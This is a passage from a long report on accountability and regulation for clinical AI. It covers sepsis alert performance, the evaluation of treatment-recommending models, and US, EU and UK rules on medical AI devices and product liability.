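| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

At these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected, and that mistake would be the hospital's. The 60% detection rate leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model isn't reliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the detection rate to about 42%.

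The model seems to perform worst in intensive care, where patients are sickest. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. One likely reason is that most intensive care patients already have abnormal readings, so sepsis stands out less. An intensive care unit that relied on a hospital-wide figure would overestimate how well the model works for its patients.

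Dutta and colleagues also found that the number of sepsis cases depended heavily on the definition. Of 198,494 encounters, 5,832 involved sepsis under the definition most common in research, but only 2,366 did under the one American hospitals use for quality reporting. In a lawsuit, experts could disagree about whether an alert was false simply because they used different definitions.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. A hospital might reasonably have trusted the supplier's figures in 2018, but it would struggle to defend relying on them now without having tested the model on its own patients.

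### Do newer sepsis alerts save lives?

The strongest claims concern the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Its supplier, Bayesian Health (2026), announced in May that TREWS was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to get FDA clearance through the 510(k) route. In a study at five hospitals, TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, according to Medical Device Network. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital if clinicians acted on the alert. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded within three hours.

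The TREWS study compared alerts that clinicians acted on promptly with alerts that they didn't, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may respond faster when a ward is quiet or when the signs are obvious, and either could affect survival. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but only using what the records contained. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government evidence review, found that sepsis prediction and recognition tools had no demonstrated effect on deaths, length of stay or the process of care in adults. It rated much of the evidence as weak, so a good tool could still help.

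Any benefit in the TREWS study depended on a prompt response, so a hospital can't cite the study as a reason to trust the product if it hasn't given staff time to respond.

### Who answers for an ignored alert?

If only one alert in eight is correct, a nurse who ignores a single alert will probably be right. But if the alerts are independent, a nurse who ignores eight in a row has about a 66% chance of missing at least one patient with sepsis (1 − (7/8)⁸). So ignoring all of them is hard to defend, even though ignoring any one looks reasonable.

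If checking a patient takes ten minutes, the 181 alerts in the example require about 30 hours of work to find 23 patients, or 79 minutes per patient found. Repeated alerts add to the work. Wong and colleagues calculated that a hospital using the second version would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. At ten minutes each, that is about three and a half to six hours of checking per case.

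An intensive care unit might decide the time is well spent, since sepsis can kill quickly, but the hospital has to make that decision and provide the staff. If the hospital has told nurses to look at each flagged patient within 30 minutes and has given them time to do so, a nurse who doesn't look should explain why. If it has switched the alerts on and left busy nurses to cope, most of the responsibility for an ignored alert belongs to the hospital. The developer should be responsible for telling hospitals how many alerts will be false, and for the accuracy of its figures.

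An ignored alert is much easier to prove than a missing one, because the log records a time and perhaps a name. Mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed a brain bleed when the AI had flagged it. In intensive care, a lawyer could show a jury the one alert that a nurse dismissed and leave out the dozens of false ones before it, so a fair investigation would examine the nurse's whole shift.

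Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the alert burden but didn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Silencing alerts can also cause staff to miss sepsis that develops later. Suppose a nurse responds to an alert at noon and correctly finds no sepsis, but the patient becomes septic at four. The software sends nothing until eight. The nurse did what the hospital asked, so the people who chose the eight-hour rule should have to justify it.

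### Why treatment advice is harder to judge

The AI Clinician, the experimental system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, creates a different difficulty. Hospitals don't use it to treat patients, according to *Transforming sepsis management*, but it shows what accountability would involve if software recommended treatment. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which choices lead to the best results. It learned from past records rather than by trying out doses on patients, estimating which doses led to better survival for patients in a similar condition.

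An investigator can usually check a prediction of sepsis by waiting to see whether the patient develops it. To judge a recommended treatment, the investigator would need to compare the patient's outcome under that treatment with the outcome under another, but only one of these can be observed. If a doctor rejects advice to give more fluid and the patient dies, nobody can tell whether the fluid would have saved the patient or flooded the lungs.

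Researchers try to get around this by studying past patients whose doctors happened to choose what the software would have recommended. The comparison can mislead. In the invented example below, moderately ill patients have a 10% chance of dying and severely ill patients a 40% chance, whatever treatment the doctor chooses.

| | Doctor's choice matched the software | Doctor's choice differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
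| Moderately ill | 80 patients, 8 deaths | 20 patients, 2 deaths |
| Severely ill | 20 patients, 8 deaths | 80 patients, 32 deaths |
| All | 100 patients, 16 deaths | 100 patients, 34 deaths |

Doctors agreed with the software more often about the healthier patients, and this alone makes following it appear to halve the death rate. Researchers can correct for how sick patients were if the records show it, but not for something a doctor saw at the bedside and never wrote down.

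Past records also include few patients who were treated exactly as the software recommends, because treatment is a series of decisions. Suppose the software recommends a dose every four hours for two days, or 12 doses, and doctors have a 50% chance of choosing the same dose each time, independently of their other choices. Only one patient in 4,096 would have received the whole recommended course, or about 24 of 100,000 past patients.

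The records contain the least evidence where the software departs most from normal practice. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors avoided blood-pressure drugs about 85% of the time and withheld all treatment about 25% of the time. Every AI policy in the study withheld all treatment less often than the doctors did. More treatment might be better, but the evidence on blood-pressure drugs comes from the roughly 15% of decisions in which doctors used them, and those patients may have differed from the rest.

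If researchers group records into four-hour blocks, they may lose track of whether a patient's blood pressure fell before or after a dose. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) and *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) examine the choice of how to divide up time. A developer should be able to explain that choice, since a doctor at the bedside would have no way of spotting its effects.

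*TECM* (2025) notes that evaluations of such systems rely mostly on expert judgement, because ethics rules out experimenting directly on patients. That seems too pessimistic as a permanent rule. Doctors run randomised trials of sepsis treatments, and a trial could offer the software's advice to some doctors while leaving the final decision to them. It would show whether the advice helps on average, but not what a different dose would have done for a particular patient. A doctor should therefore have to explain a choice rather than prove that it was the better one. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* notes that some sepsis decisions are better than others, but that clinicians can't necessarily know which when they decide.

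### From one tool to a whole unit

Freyer and colleagues sort intensive care AI into five paradigms, according to how many tasks a system performs and how many patients it covers.

| Paradigm | Example | Approved products? | Role of staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Narrow AI, one patient | Predicts low blood pressure | Yes | Decide what to do about each output |
| 2. Narrow AI, several patients | Ranks patients by their risk of deteriorating in the next six hours | Yes | Decide whom to see first |
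| 3. Broad AI, one patient | Combines notes, test results and vital signs to suggest diagnoses and next steps | None | Confirm or supervise |
| 4. Broad AI, several patients | Summarises the whole unit and proposes a task list for each patient | None | Confirm or supervise |
| 5. Orchestrating AI | Runs other systems, calls staff, triggers scans and documents what happened | None | Supervise from a distance, or possibly not at all |

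Existing rules suit the first two paradigms best, because a regulator can test a product with a fixed purpose against that purpose. The rules are harder to apply to the third and fourth, because a generative model can do many things and may answer the same question differently each time. Freyer and colleagues think regulators could still treat generative models as single devices if they updated their frameworks.

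Regulating each device separately does not fit systems in which one program's output determines whether another runs. Suppose a coordinating system runs a chest X-ray program whenever a separate sepsis program gives a score above 30. The sepsis developer then releases an update that ranks patients more accurately but gives lower scores overall. The X-ray program now runs less often, and a patient's pneumonia goes unnoticed. Both programs would pass their own tests because the fault lies in the connection between them.

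The obvious person to answer for this would be whoever set the rule at 30 or should have retested it after the update, but an orchestrating system may change such rules itself. Freyer and colleagues say such a system can't be assigned a risk class under current regulations, and they expect that dividing liability will require detailed analysis of each system and each injury. None of the approved products they list is an orchestrating system, but one, aiOS, already integrates several AI tools to coordinate care.

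They suggest that regulators approve the medical components separately and also assess how updates affect the whole. They also discuss "agentic oversight", in which a second AI system supervises the first. The second system might catch errors that happen too fast or too often for people to catch, but if it were built on a similar model, it could miss the same errors as the first. It would also add another developer to the parties who can blame one another. Freyer and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and want every failure of the supervising system to be traceable to someone with a clear responsibility.

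### When software ranks patients

A system that ranks patients can harm one patient by scoring another wrongly. If a doctor can see only five of 20 patients in the next hour, an inflated score that moves one patient up to fifth place pushes another down to sixth. The sixth patient's own score may be accurate, and no alert or error message will record that the other patient's score made them wait longer.

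The same bias in a severity score can lower patients' priority in one use and raise it in another. *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist* (Tan, Modra and Hensman, 2025) describes how the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a severity score that many AI models use, overestimated Black patients' risk of death. In triage tools for scarce intensive care resources, this put more Black patients in a lower-priority group because they seemed less likely to survive. In a list of patients to check for deterioration, the same overestimate would move them up. A hospital therefore can't assume that a score that is fair for one purpose is fair for another.

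Common accuracy tests can miss a model that scores one group of patients too low. Wong and colleagues found no major sign that the second version of Epic's sepsis model worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. They compared the AUROC for each group, which measures how well the model ranks patients *within* that group. If a model scored every surgical patient ten points too low, the AUROC among surgical patients would stay the same, but they would all rank too low on a list of all patients. Comparing each group's scores with how often its members develop sepsis would help to reveal this error, and the audit by Wong and colleagues reported both.

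Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019) warn in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* that pessimistic predictions can also appear to confirm themselves if nobody checks them. If software gives a patient little chance of survival and doctors withdraw treatment as a result, the patient will probably die, and the prediction will look correct in the records. A developer who later trains a new model on those records could build the mistake into it.

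Beil and colleagues go further and argue that, when assessing an individual, there is no objective difference between a predicted mortality of 10% and one of 90%. Either patient could live or die, but a doctor with one free bed and two such patients has to choose, and well-tested probabilities are a better guide than none. Their suggestion to observe the patient for a time before deciding is more useful, at least when the unit has a bed for this.

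A hospital can give priority to the sickest patients, to those most likely to benefit, or to those who have waited longest. This is a moral choice, and a developer may already have made it by deciding what the model predicts. The hospital should make the choice openly before it uses the model's ranked list of patients, and be ready to explain it to the family of a patient near the bottom.

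## What do American rules require, and what do they leave to the user?

In the United States, the FDA reviews AI software only if it counts as a medical device, and other agencies cover some of what the FDA leaves out. According to Conteh and colleagues, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) sets conditions for hospitals that take part in its programmes, and the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive claims. No agency follows a product from design to use with patients. For example, suppose the ward is in an American hospital and the developer is preparing to sell the deterioration alert in 2026.

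### Is the alert a medical device?

Software for diagnosing or treating patients normally counts as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software for health professionals. To be exempt, the software must meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with dozens of examples.

| To be exempt, software must | Meets the criterion | Fails it |
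| --- | --- | --- |
| Not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Uses one laboratory glucose result | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Display or analyse medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine |
| Support a professional with recommendations, without issuing a specific directive | Ranks treatment options for arthritis | Raises an alarm for sepsis |
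| Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation | Ranks cancer drugs and provides the full reports of the studies it used | Ranks depression treatments without providing the full reports |

The deterioration alert is almost certainly a device, because the FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings and alerts staff to signs of deterioration. Hourly readings form a pattern, and a clinician responding to an urgent alarm is unlikely to have time to review its basis. The FDA also notes that automation bias can lead people to do nothing because the software didn't prompt them, which is close to what happened to the nurse.

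Under the fourth criterion, developers of less urgent software can sometimes avoid regulation by disclosing more about it. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program is a device because its developer hasn't properly explained what information it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

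### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease. Critics, including the chair of the Senate health committee, thought this went beyond the statute and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA had defended several of its stricter positions as recently as January 2025, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*.

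Under the revised guidance, the FDA won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours instead, the FDA would still regulate it.

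Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA doesn't say where the line falls between those two time frames, that it made these changes without seeking public comment, and that it can withdraw its leniency later. They think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

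Generative software is harder to classify. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that language models fail the fourth criterion, because a model's explanation is just more generated text and its citations may be false or not support its claims. That seems too strict if applied to every use. The FDA asks for a summary of the method and data, not an account of each calculation, and a doctor can check a suggested dose against a guideline without knowing how the model produced it. But if the doctor has to check every citation, the software may save little time. Freyer and colleagues list one generative decision-support product, Glass Health, as already on the market and unregulated.

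The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and developers initially decide for themselves whether their software is a device. Hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model years before the FDA cleared TREWS, which its supplier calls the first continuous AI sepsis monitor with 510(k) clearance. So a hospital can't assume the FDA has reviewed an alert just because the alert fits the agency's description of a device.

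### What a device has to show

The developer of the deterioration alert would probably use the 510(k) route and compare its product with a similar monitor already on sale. If there were no suitable device for comparison, the developer could use the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the new product is itself safe and effective. Premarket approval is mainly for high-risk devices.

A 510(k) comparison with an earlier device can rest on technical tests and stored patient data. The earlier device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still earlier one. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* explains that such chains can go back to devices sold before 1976. About a third of AI devices cleared this way trace back to devices without AI, according to Lin and colleagues.

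If each new device is compared only with its predecessor, small losses in performance can add up unnoticed. Suppose the first device detects 90% of cases, and each of five successors detects two percentage points fewer than the one before. Each looks similar to its predecessor, but the last detects only 80%. The FDA doesn't automatically accept a two-point loss, and many successors will be better than their predecessors.

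In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% of devices had no reported clinical testing, 68.6% had a retrospective analysis, and 8.6% had a formal clinical trial. Retrospective testing makes sense for software that measures bones on an X-ray, because the X-ray is the same whether or not anyone acts on the result. Such testing is much less informative about an alert, which helps patients only if staff respond.

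In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of these trials mainly measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The researchers relied on links in FDA summaries to find trials, so they could have missed some. They counted 12 devices with peer-reviewed publications, whereas Lin and colleagues searched by product and company name and found publications for 272 of 691 devices. There is clearly more research than the count of 12 suggests, though much of it may provide little evidence on whether patients benefit.

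Hospitals also have trouble finding basic figures. In Lin and colleagues' study, only 43 of the 691 FDA summaries reported a positive predictive value. A summary for the deterioration alert could easily also omit how well it works for surgical patients.

### How a model can change after clearance

A developer normally needs a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes in advance. Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the changes, explains how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

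The plan for the deterioration alert might allow the developer to retrain the model every year, provided the new version detects at least as many deteriorating patients as the old one. An update could meet that condition and still be worse for surgical patients.

| Deteriorating patients | Caught by old version | Caught by new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 medical | 720 (80%) | 765 (85%) |
| 100 surgical | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
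| All 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 805 (80.5%) |

The developer could release this update without a new application, even though it misses 20 more surgical patients. A better plan would set a minimum performance for each important patient group. It would also require the developer to tell hospitals when a new version arrives, since a threshold that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

Such a plan covers the developer's changes. If the product lets hospitals choose their own threshold, the FDA wouldn't normally review this hospital's decision to raise it in the spring.

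### What happens after sale

Under the FDA's medical device reporting regulation, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. A hospital has 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. The hospital doesn't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

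These duties begin only when someone learns of an event and suspects the device, so they do little to reveal misses that nobody connects with the software. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that the FDA also does monitoring that the public can't see, so a lack of published evidence doesn't prove a lack of oversight. Without that evidence, though, hospitals and patients can't judge a product for themselves.

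The FDA asked in 2025 how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association replied that oversight should reflect each device's risk, and it also raised the issue of funding for AI deployment and oversight. Funding matters because finding missed cases takes staff time, and a small hospital may have nobody to do it.

### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

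Besides its two-axis risk scale, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests ways to test generative devices before sale (described in Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). A device would first undergo standard tests of medical knowledge and safe behaviour. The developer would then check it in conditions closer to practice, for example by running it silently alongside clinicians. The approach is loosely based on how doctors train, qualify and are reassessed.

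The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. Its success would depend on the monitoring. One proposed method is for clinicians to review a sample of outputs.

Suppose clinicians check 200 outputs a month and raise a concern if they find at least four serious errors. If the true error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, they have about a 57% chance of raising a concern in a given month. At the original 1% rate, they would raise a false concern in about one month in seven. A larger sample would help, but someone has to pay for the extra checks. For rare errors, monitoring may take a long time to produce the evidence that a developer didn't provide before sale.

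Many generative AI devices will run on a model from another company, which may update it without the device maker's involvement. According to Covington, the FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product and has asked how contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect updates. Model suppliers could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device makers to cite. If a supplier chose not to, the device maker would have to answer for a model it knows little about.

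The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *RAPS's GenAI*, which is published by a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The AMA, which represents American doctors, has also called for oversight based on risk. Supporters of that approach could still disagree widely about who should do the monitoring. The paper is neither a rule nor draft guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The paper also doesn't settle which generative tools count as devices.

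### Transparency rules for health records

ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024), which updated the agency's certification programme, requires developers of certified record software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supply with it. People often call this disclosure a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists items such as the tool's intended use, unsuitable uses, descriptions of its training and test data, and whether it uses particular demographic data. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

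If the deterioration alert came with the hospital's record system, the hospital could look up what the developer had disclosed about the alert's training data. If a separate company sold it directly to the hospital, the rule might not apply. The rule also doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require anyone to read the disclosures. A nurse busy with patients won't read them, so they would be useful mainly to whoever chooses the alert's threshold.

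ONC has proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model-card requirements completely (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). ONC's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The public comment period closed in February 2026, and ONC still listed HTI-5 as a proposal in August. If ONC adopts the rule as written, the requirements would end as soon as ONC publishes the final version, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

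Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* calls the cards some of the only federal transparency requirements for healthcare AI, though it's unclear whether anyone uses them. Removing them would also be hard to reconcile with the FDA's exemption, which assumes that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Developers of exempt software would still have to provide enough information to meet the fourth criterion, but no agency routinely checks whether they do.

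### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. A 2024 rule has required these hospitals since May 2025 to make "reasonable efforts" to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. To judge whether a hospital has complied, HHS considers its size and resources, what the developer told it, whether it used the tool as intended, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools.

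A large health system that never asked about a tool's inputs would have trouble showing that it made reasonable efforts, while a small clinic that relied on a clear answer from the developer might be able to. Model cards help because they disclose a tool's use of demographic data. If HTI-5 removed them, hospitals would have the same duty but lose a convenient source of this information.

Looking for sensitive inputs won't find every discriminatory tool. The algorithm that treated healthcare costs as a measure of need didn't use race, yet it underestimated how ill Black patients were. The general ban on discrimination could still apply, but the hospital would have to compare scores with patients' actual health to find the problem. The rule also wouldn't help with the deterioration alert's weakness, because having had surgery isn't a protected characteristic.

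### State laws, and attempts to override them

State laws add duties that vary by state. California requires health providers to label clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, and to explain how to reach a human. A message is exempt if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The exemption gives clinics a reason to review messages, but a hurried clinician could approve a false one, and the clinic would not have to tell the patient that AI wrote it.

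Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about its use. Illinois bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy directly with clients, and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. These rules require a person to check the AI, but don't ensure that the person has time to do it properly. Utah has been more permissive, with a pilot in which AI renews some prescriptions.

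The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill would have placed a moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so clinicians have to follow these laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

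### Harms that no regulator checks

Several kinds of harm fall between these rules, or come to a regulator's attention only after someone complains.

| Harm | Why regulators may not check for it |
| --- | --- |
| A false sentence in an AI-written clinical note | Developers generally treat note-writing software as administrative, so the FDA doesn't review it |
| A wrong long-term risk score | The FDA may choose not to enforce device requirements |
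| A patient missed because a hospital raised a threshold | The FDA reviews the product, not each hospital's settings |
| A gradual loss of accuracy | Reporting duties depend on individual events |
| A doctor misled by a consumer chatbot | Its developer may not sell it for medical use |

It can be unclear whether software counts as a medical device, as opioid risk scores show. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* says that NarxCare, which gives clinicians a score for a patient's risk from opioids, falls outside the device definition and so avoids FDA review before sale. It also describes growing reports of clinicians refusing patients pain treatment because of such scores. But *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* advises assuming that such scores will trigger device requirements unless they are transparent and don't direct treatment. A patient whose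 doctor refuses treatment because of a score can't easily tell whether anyone should have tested it.

### Do lighter rules help patients?

Supporters of lighter rules rightly point out that a tool that prevents injuries can't help anyone while its developer waits for permission to sell it. Reviewing every program that lists treatment options would also take FDA staff away from products that could do more harm. And strict rules can favour companies that take legal risks. In the related field of wellness devices, Gonzalez and Newberger describe smaller, cautious companies that asked the FDA for advice and learned that their products counted as medical devices, while large companies sold similar ones without review.

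The strength of this argument depends partly on how quickly someone finds the bad tools. Suppose developers have ten new tools. Eight would each prevent 50 serious injuries a year, and the other two would each cause 150. A review would delay all ten by a year but keep the two bad ones off the market. Without the review, the good tools would prevent 400 injuries during that year, but the bad tools would cause 300 injuries every year they stayed in use. Skipping the review is better only if hospitals or regulators remove the bad tools within 16 months.

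These figures are invented, and a real review would let some bad tools through and block some good ones. But they show why lighter rules before sale need better detection afterwards. Hospitals and the FDA's reporting system already miss so many errors that it seems risky to loosen the rules before detection improves, at least for tools whose mistakes are serious and hard to notice. The case for leaving a tool unregulated is much stronger for a program that reminds doctors about vaccinations.

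Lighter rules also leave more of the checking to hospitals and clinicians. When the FDA doesn't review a tool, each hospital has to test it or trust the developer, and the clinician is the last person who can catch a fault they both miss. Conteh and colleagues list hospitals' unequal capacity to govern AI among the main gaps in American regulation. A large academic hospital can test an alert on thousands of its own surgical patients, while a rural hospital using the same product may have no data scientist and too few cases to notice a fault.

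## What do European and British rules require, and who must prove fault?

European Union (EU) law exempts much less clinical software from review than American law does, and from December 2026 it makes developers easier to sue. Regulators enforce its safety rules, mainly the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, which apply before anyone gets hurt. Its liability rules apply when a patient asks a court for compensation. Breaking a safety rule can make a patient's claim easier to prove, but doesn't by itself entitle the patient to compensation. Britain has left the EU and still uses older versions of both kinds of rule.

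### How a device gets certified

If the ward were in an EU country, its deterioration alert would count as a medical device, because the Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745 covers software with a medical purpose. Freyer and colleagues say this includes decision support, so a developer can't avoid regulation by letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, though it sometimes can in the United States.

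The Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors vital signs is class IIb if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger, so the alert would probably be at least IIb.

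Developers can certify most class I devices themselves. For higher classes, they need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a national authority has approved to assess products. The notified body checks the developer's quality system and technical documents, including its clinical evidence. The Regulation has no explicit equivalent of the American change control plan, and developers must go back to the notified body when they make a substantial change.

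After a device goes on sale, the developer must collect data on how it performs and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. The developer must also report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. Such a rise could reveal performance drift that no single report would show, but only if someone notices the incidents.

### What the AI Act adds

The Medical Device Regulation mostly covers the developer's product, so it does little to regulate a hospital that raises a threshold. The AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in all sectors, also gives duties to deployers, such as hospitals. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI medical devices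 need this assessment.

| Duty | Who has it | What it would mean for the deterioration alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Developer | Identify foreseeable ways the alert could harm patients, and reduce them |
| Data quality | Developer | Train and test on data that represent the intended patients, including surgical ones |
| Instructions | Developer | Tell the hospital how accurate the alert is and where it is weak |
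| Logs | Developer builds them in, and the hospital keeps those it controls | Record events automatically, and keep the records for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Developer designs for it, and the hospital assigns people | Give trained staff the authority and support to override the alert |
| Monitoring | Hospital | Follow the instructions, and stop using the alert and warn the developer if it seems dangerous |

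These duties would have covered much of what went wrong on the ward. The developer would have had to deal with the shortage of surgical patients in its data, and the hospital would have had to check whether the instructions allowed the higher threshold.

The logging duty has two weaknesses. For medical devices, the Act doesn't list what each entry must contain, so a compliant log could omit the inputs an investigator needs. The six-month retention period is also too short for some errors. A patient whose cancer the software missed may not find out for years, and by then the hospital may have deleted the record, unless another law requires it to keep records for longer.

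The Act requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial still missed planted errors despite being trained in AI. The Act also creates a right to an explanation of some decisions based on AI, but only for systems on a separate list of sensitive uses. Ward alerts aren't on that list, so the dead man's family has no such right under the Act.

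### Which dates apply to medical devices

None of the duties in the table applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The EU said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess products.

| System | When high-risk duties apply |
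| --- | --- |
| AI on the list of sensitive uses, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| AI medical devices that need a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |

A triage program could be both a medical device and a listed use. The developer would then follow the device assessment procedure, but the wording suggests that the earlier date would apply.

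The exception for older systems could last a long time. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* says that it covers a type and model, not each copy. If the developer first sells the alert in 2027 and never significantly changes its design, a private hospital could buy a new copy in 2029, and neither the developer nor the hospital would have high-risk duties. The exception also gives the developer a reason to delay a redesign that would help surgical patients.

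Developers and hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", although the Omnibus made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Device makers have lobbied against having to follow both the AI Act and medical device law. Taylor Wessing reports that the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act where other product laws largely take over, but the final deal left them under both laws. Instead, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will relax because device law already provides equal protection. It can relax most of the developer's duties but not the hospital's, which are in an article it may not limit.

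In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger reform, which would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. The Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to it. Sparing developers from describing the same risk in two formats seems sensible. But if the reform treated devices as the Omnibus now treats machinery, the hospital's duties under the AI Act would no longer apply. Unless device law included its own version of those duties, nobody would have an EU duty to think about the threshold.

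### Suing over a defective product

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products. Both make developers strictly liable for defective products, but the new directive makes claims easier to prove.

It expressly includes software, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. Under the 1985 directive, lawyers disagreed about whether software sold on its own was a product. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

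Developers are also liable for updates. Under the old rules, a developer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first put the product into circulation. It can no longer use this defence if the defect came from an update it controlled, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A major update may count as a new product, which could bring software first sold in 2025 under the new rules. A hospital that retrains a model without the developer's approval could itself become liable as the manufacturer if the change is substantial. Choosing a threshold from the options the developer provides probably doesn't count as a substantial change.

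Courts can now order a developer to disclose evidence once a patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. A developer could also ask for the patient's relevant evidence.

A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the developer doesn't disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose;
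- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered;
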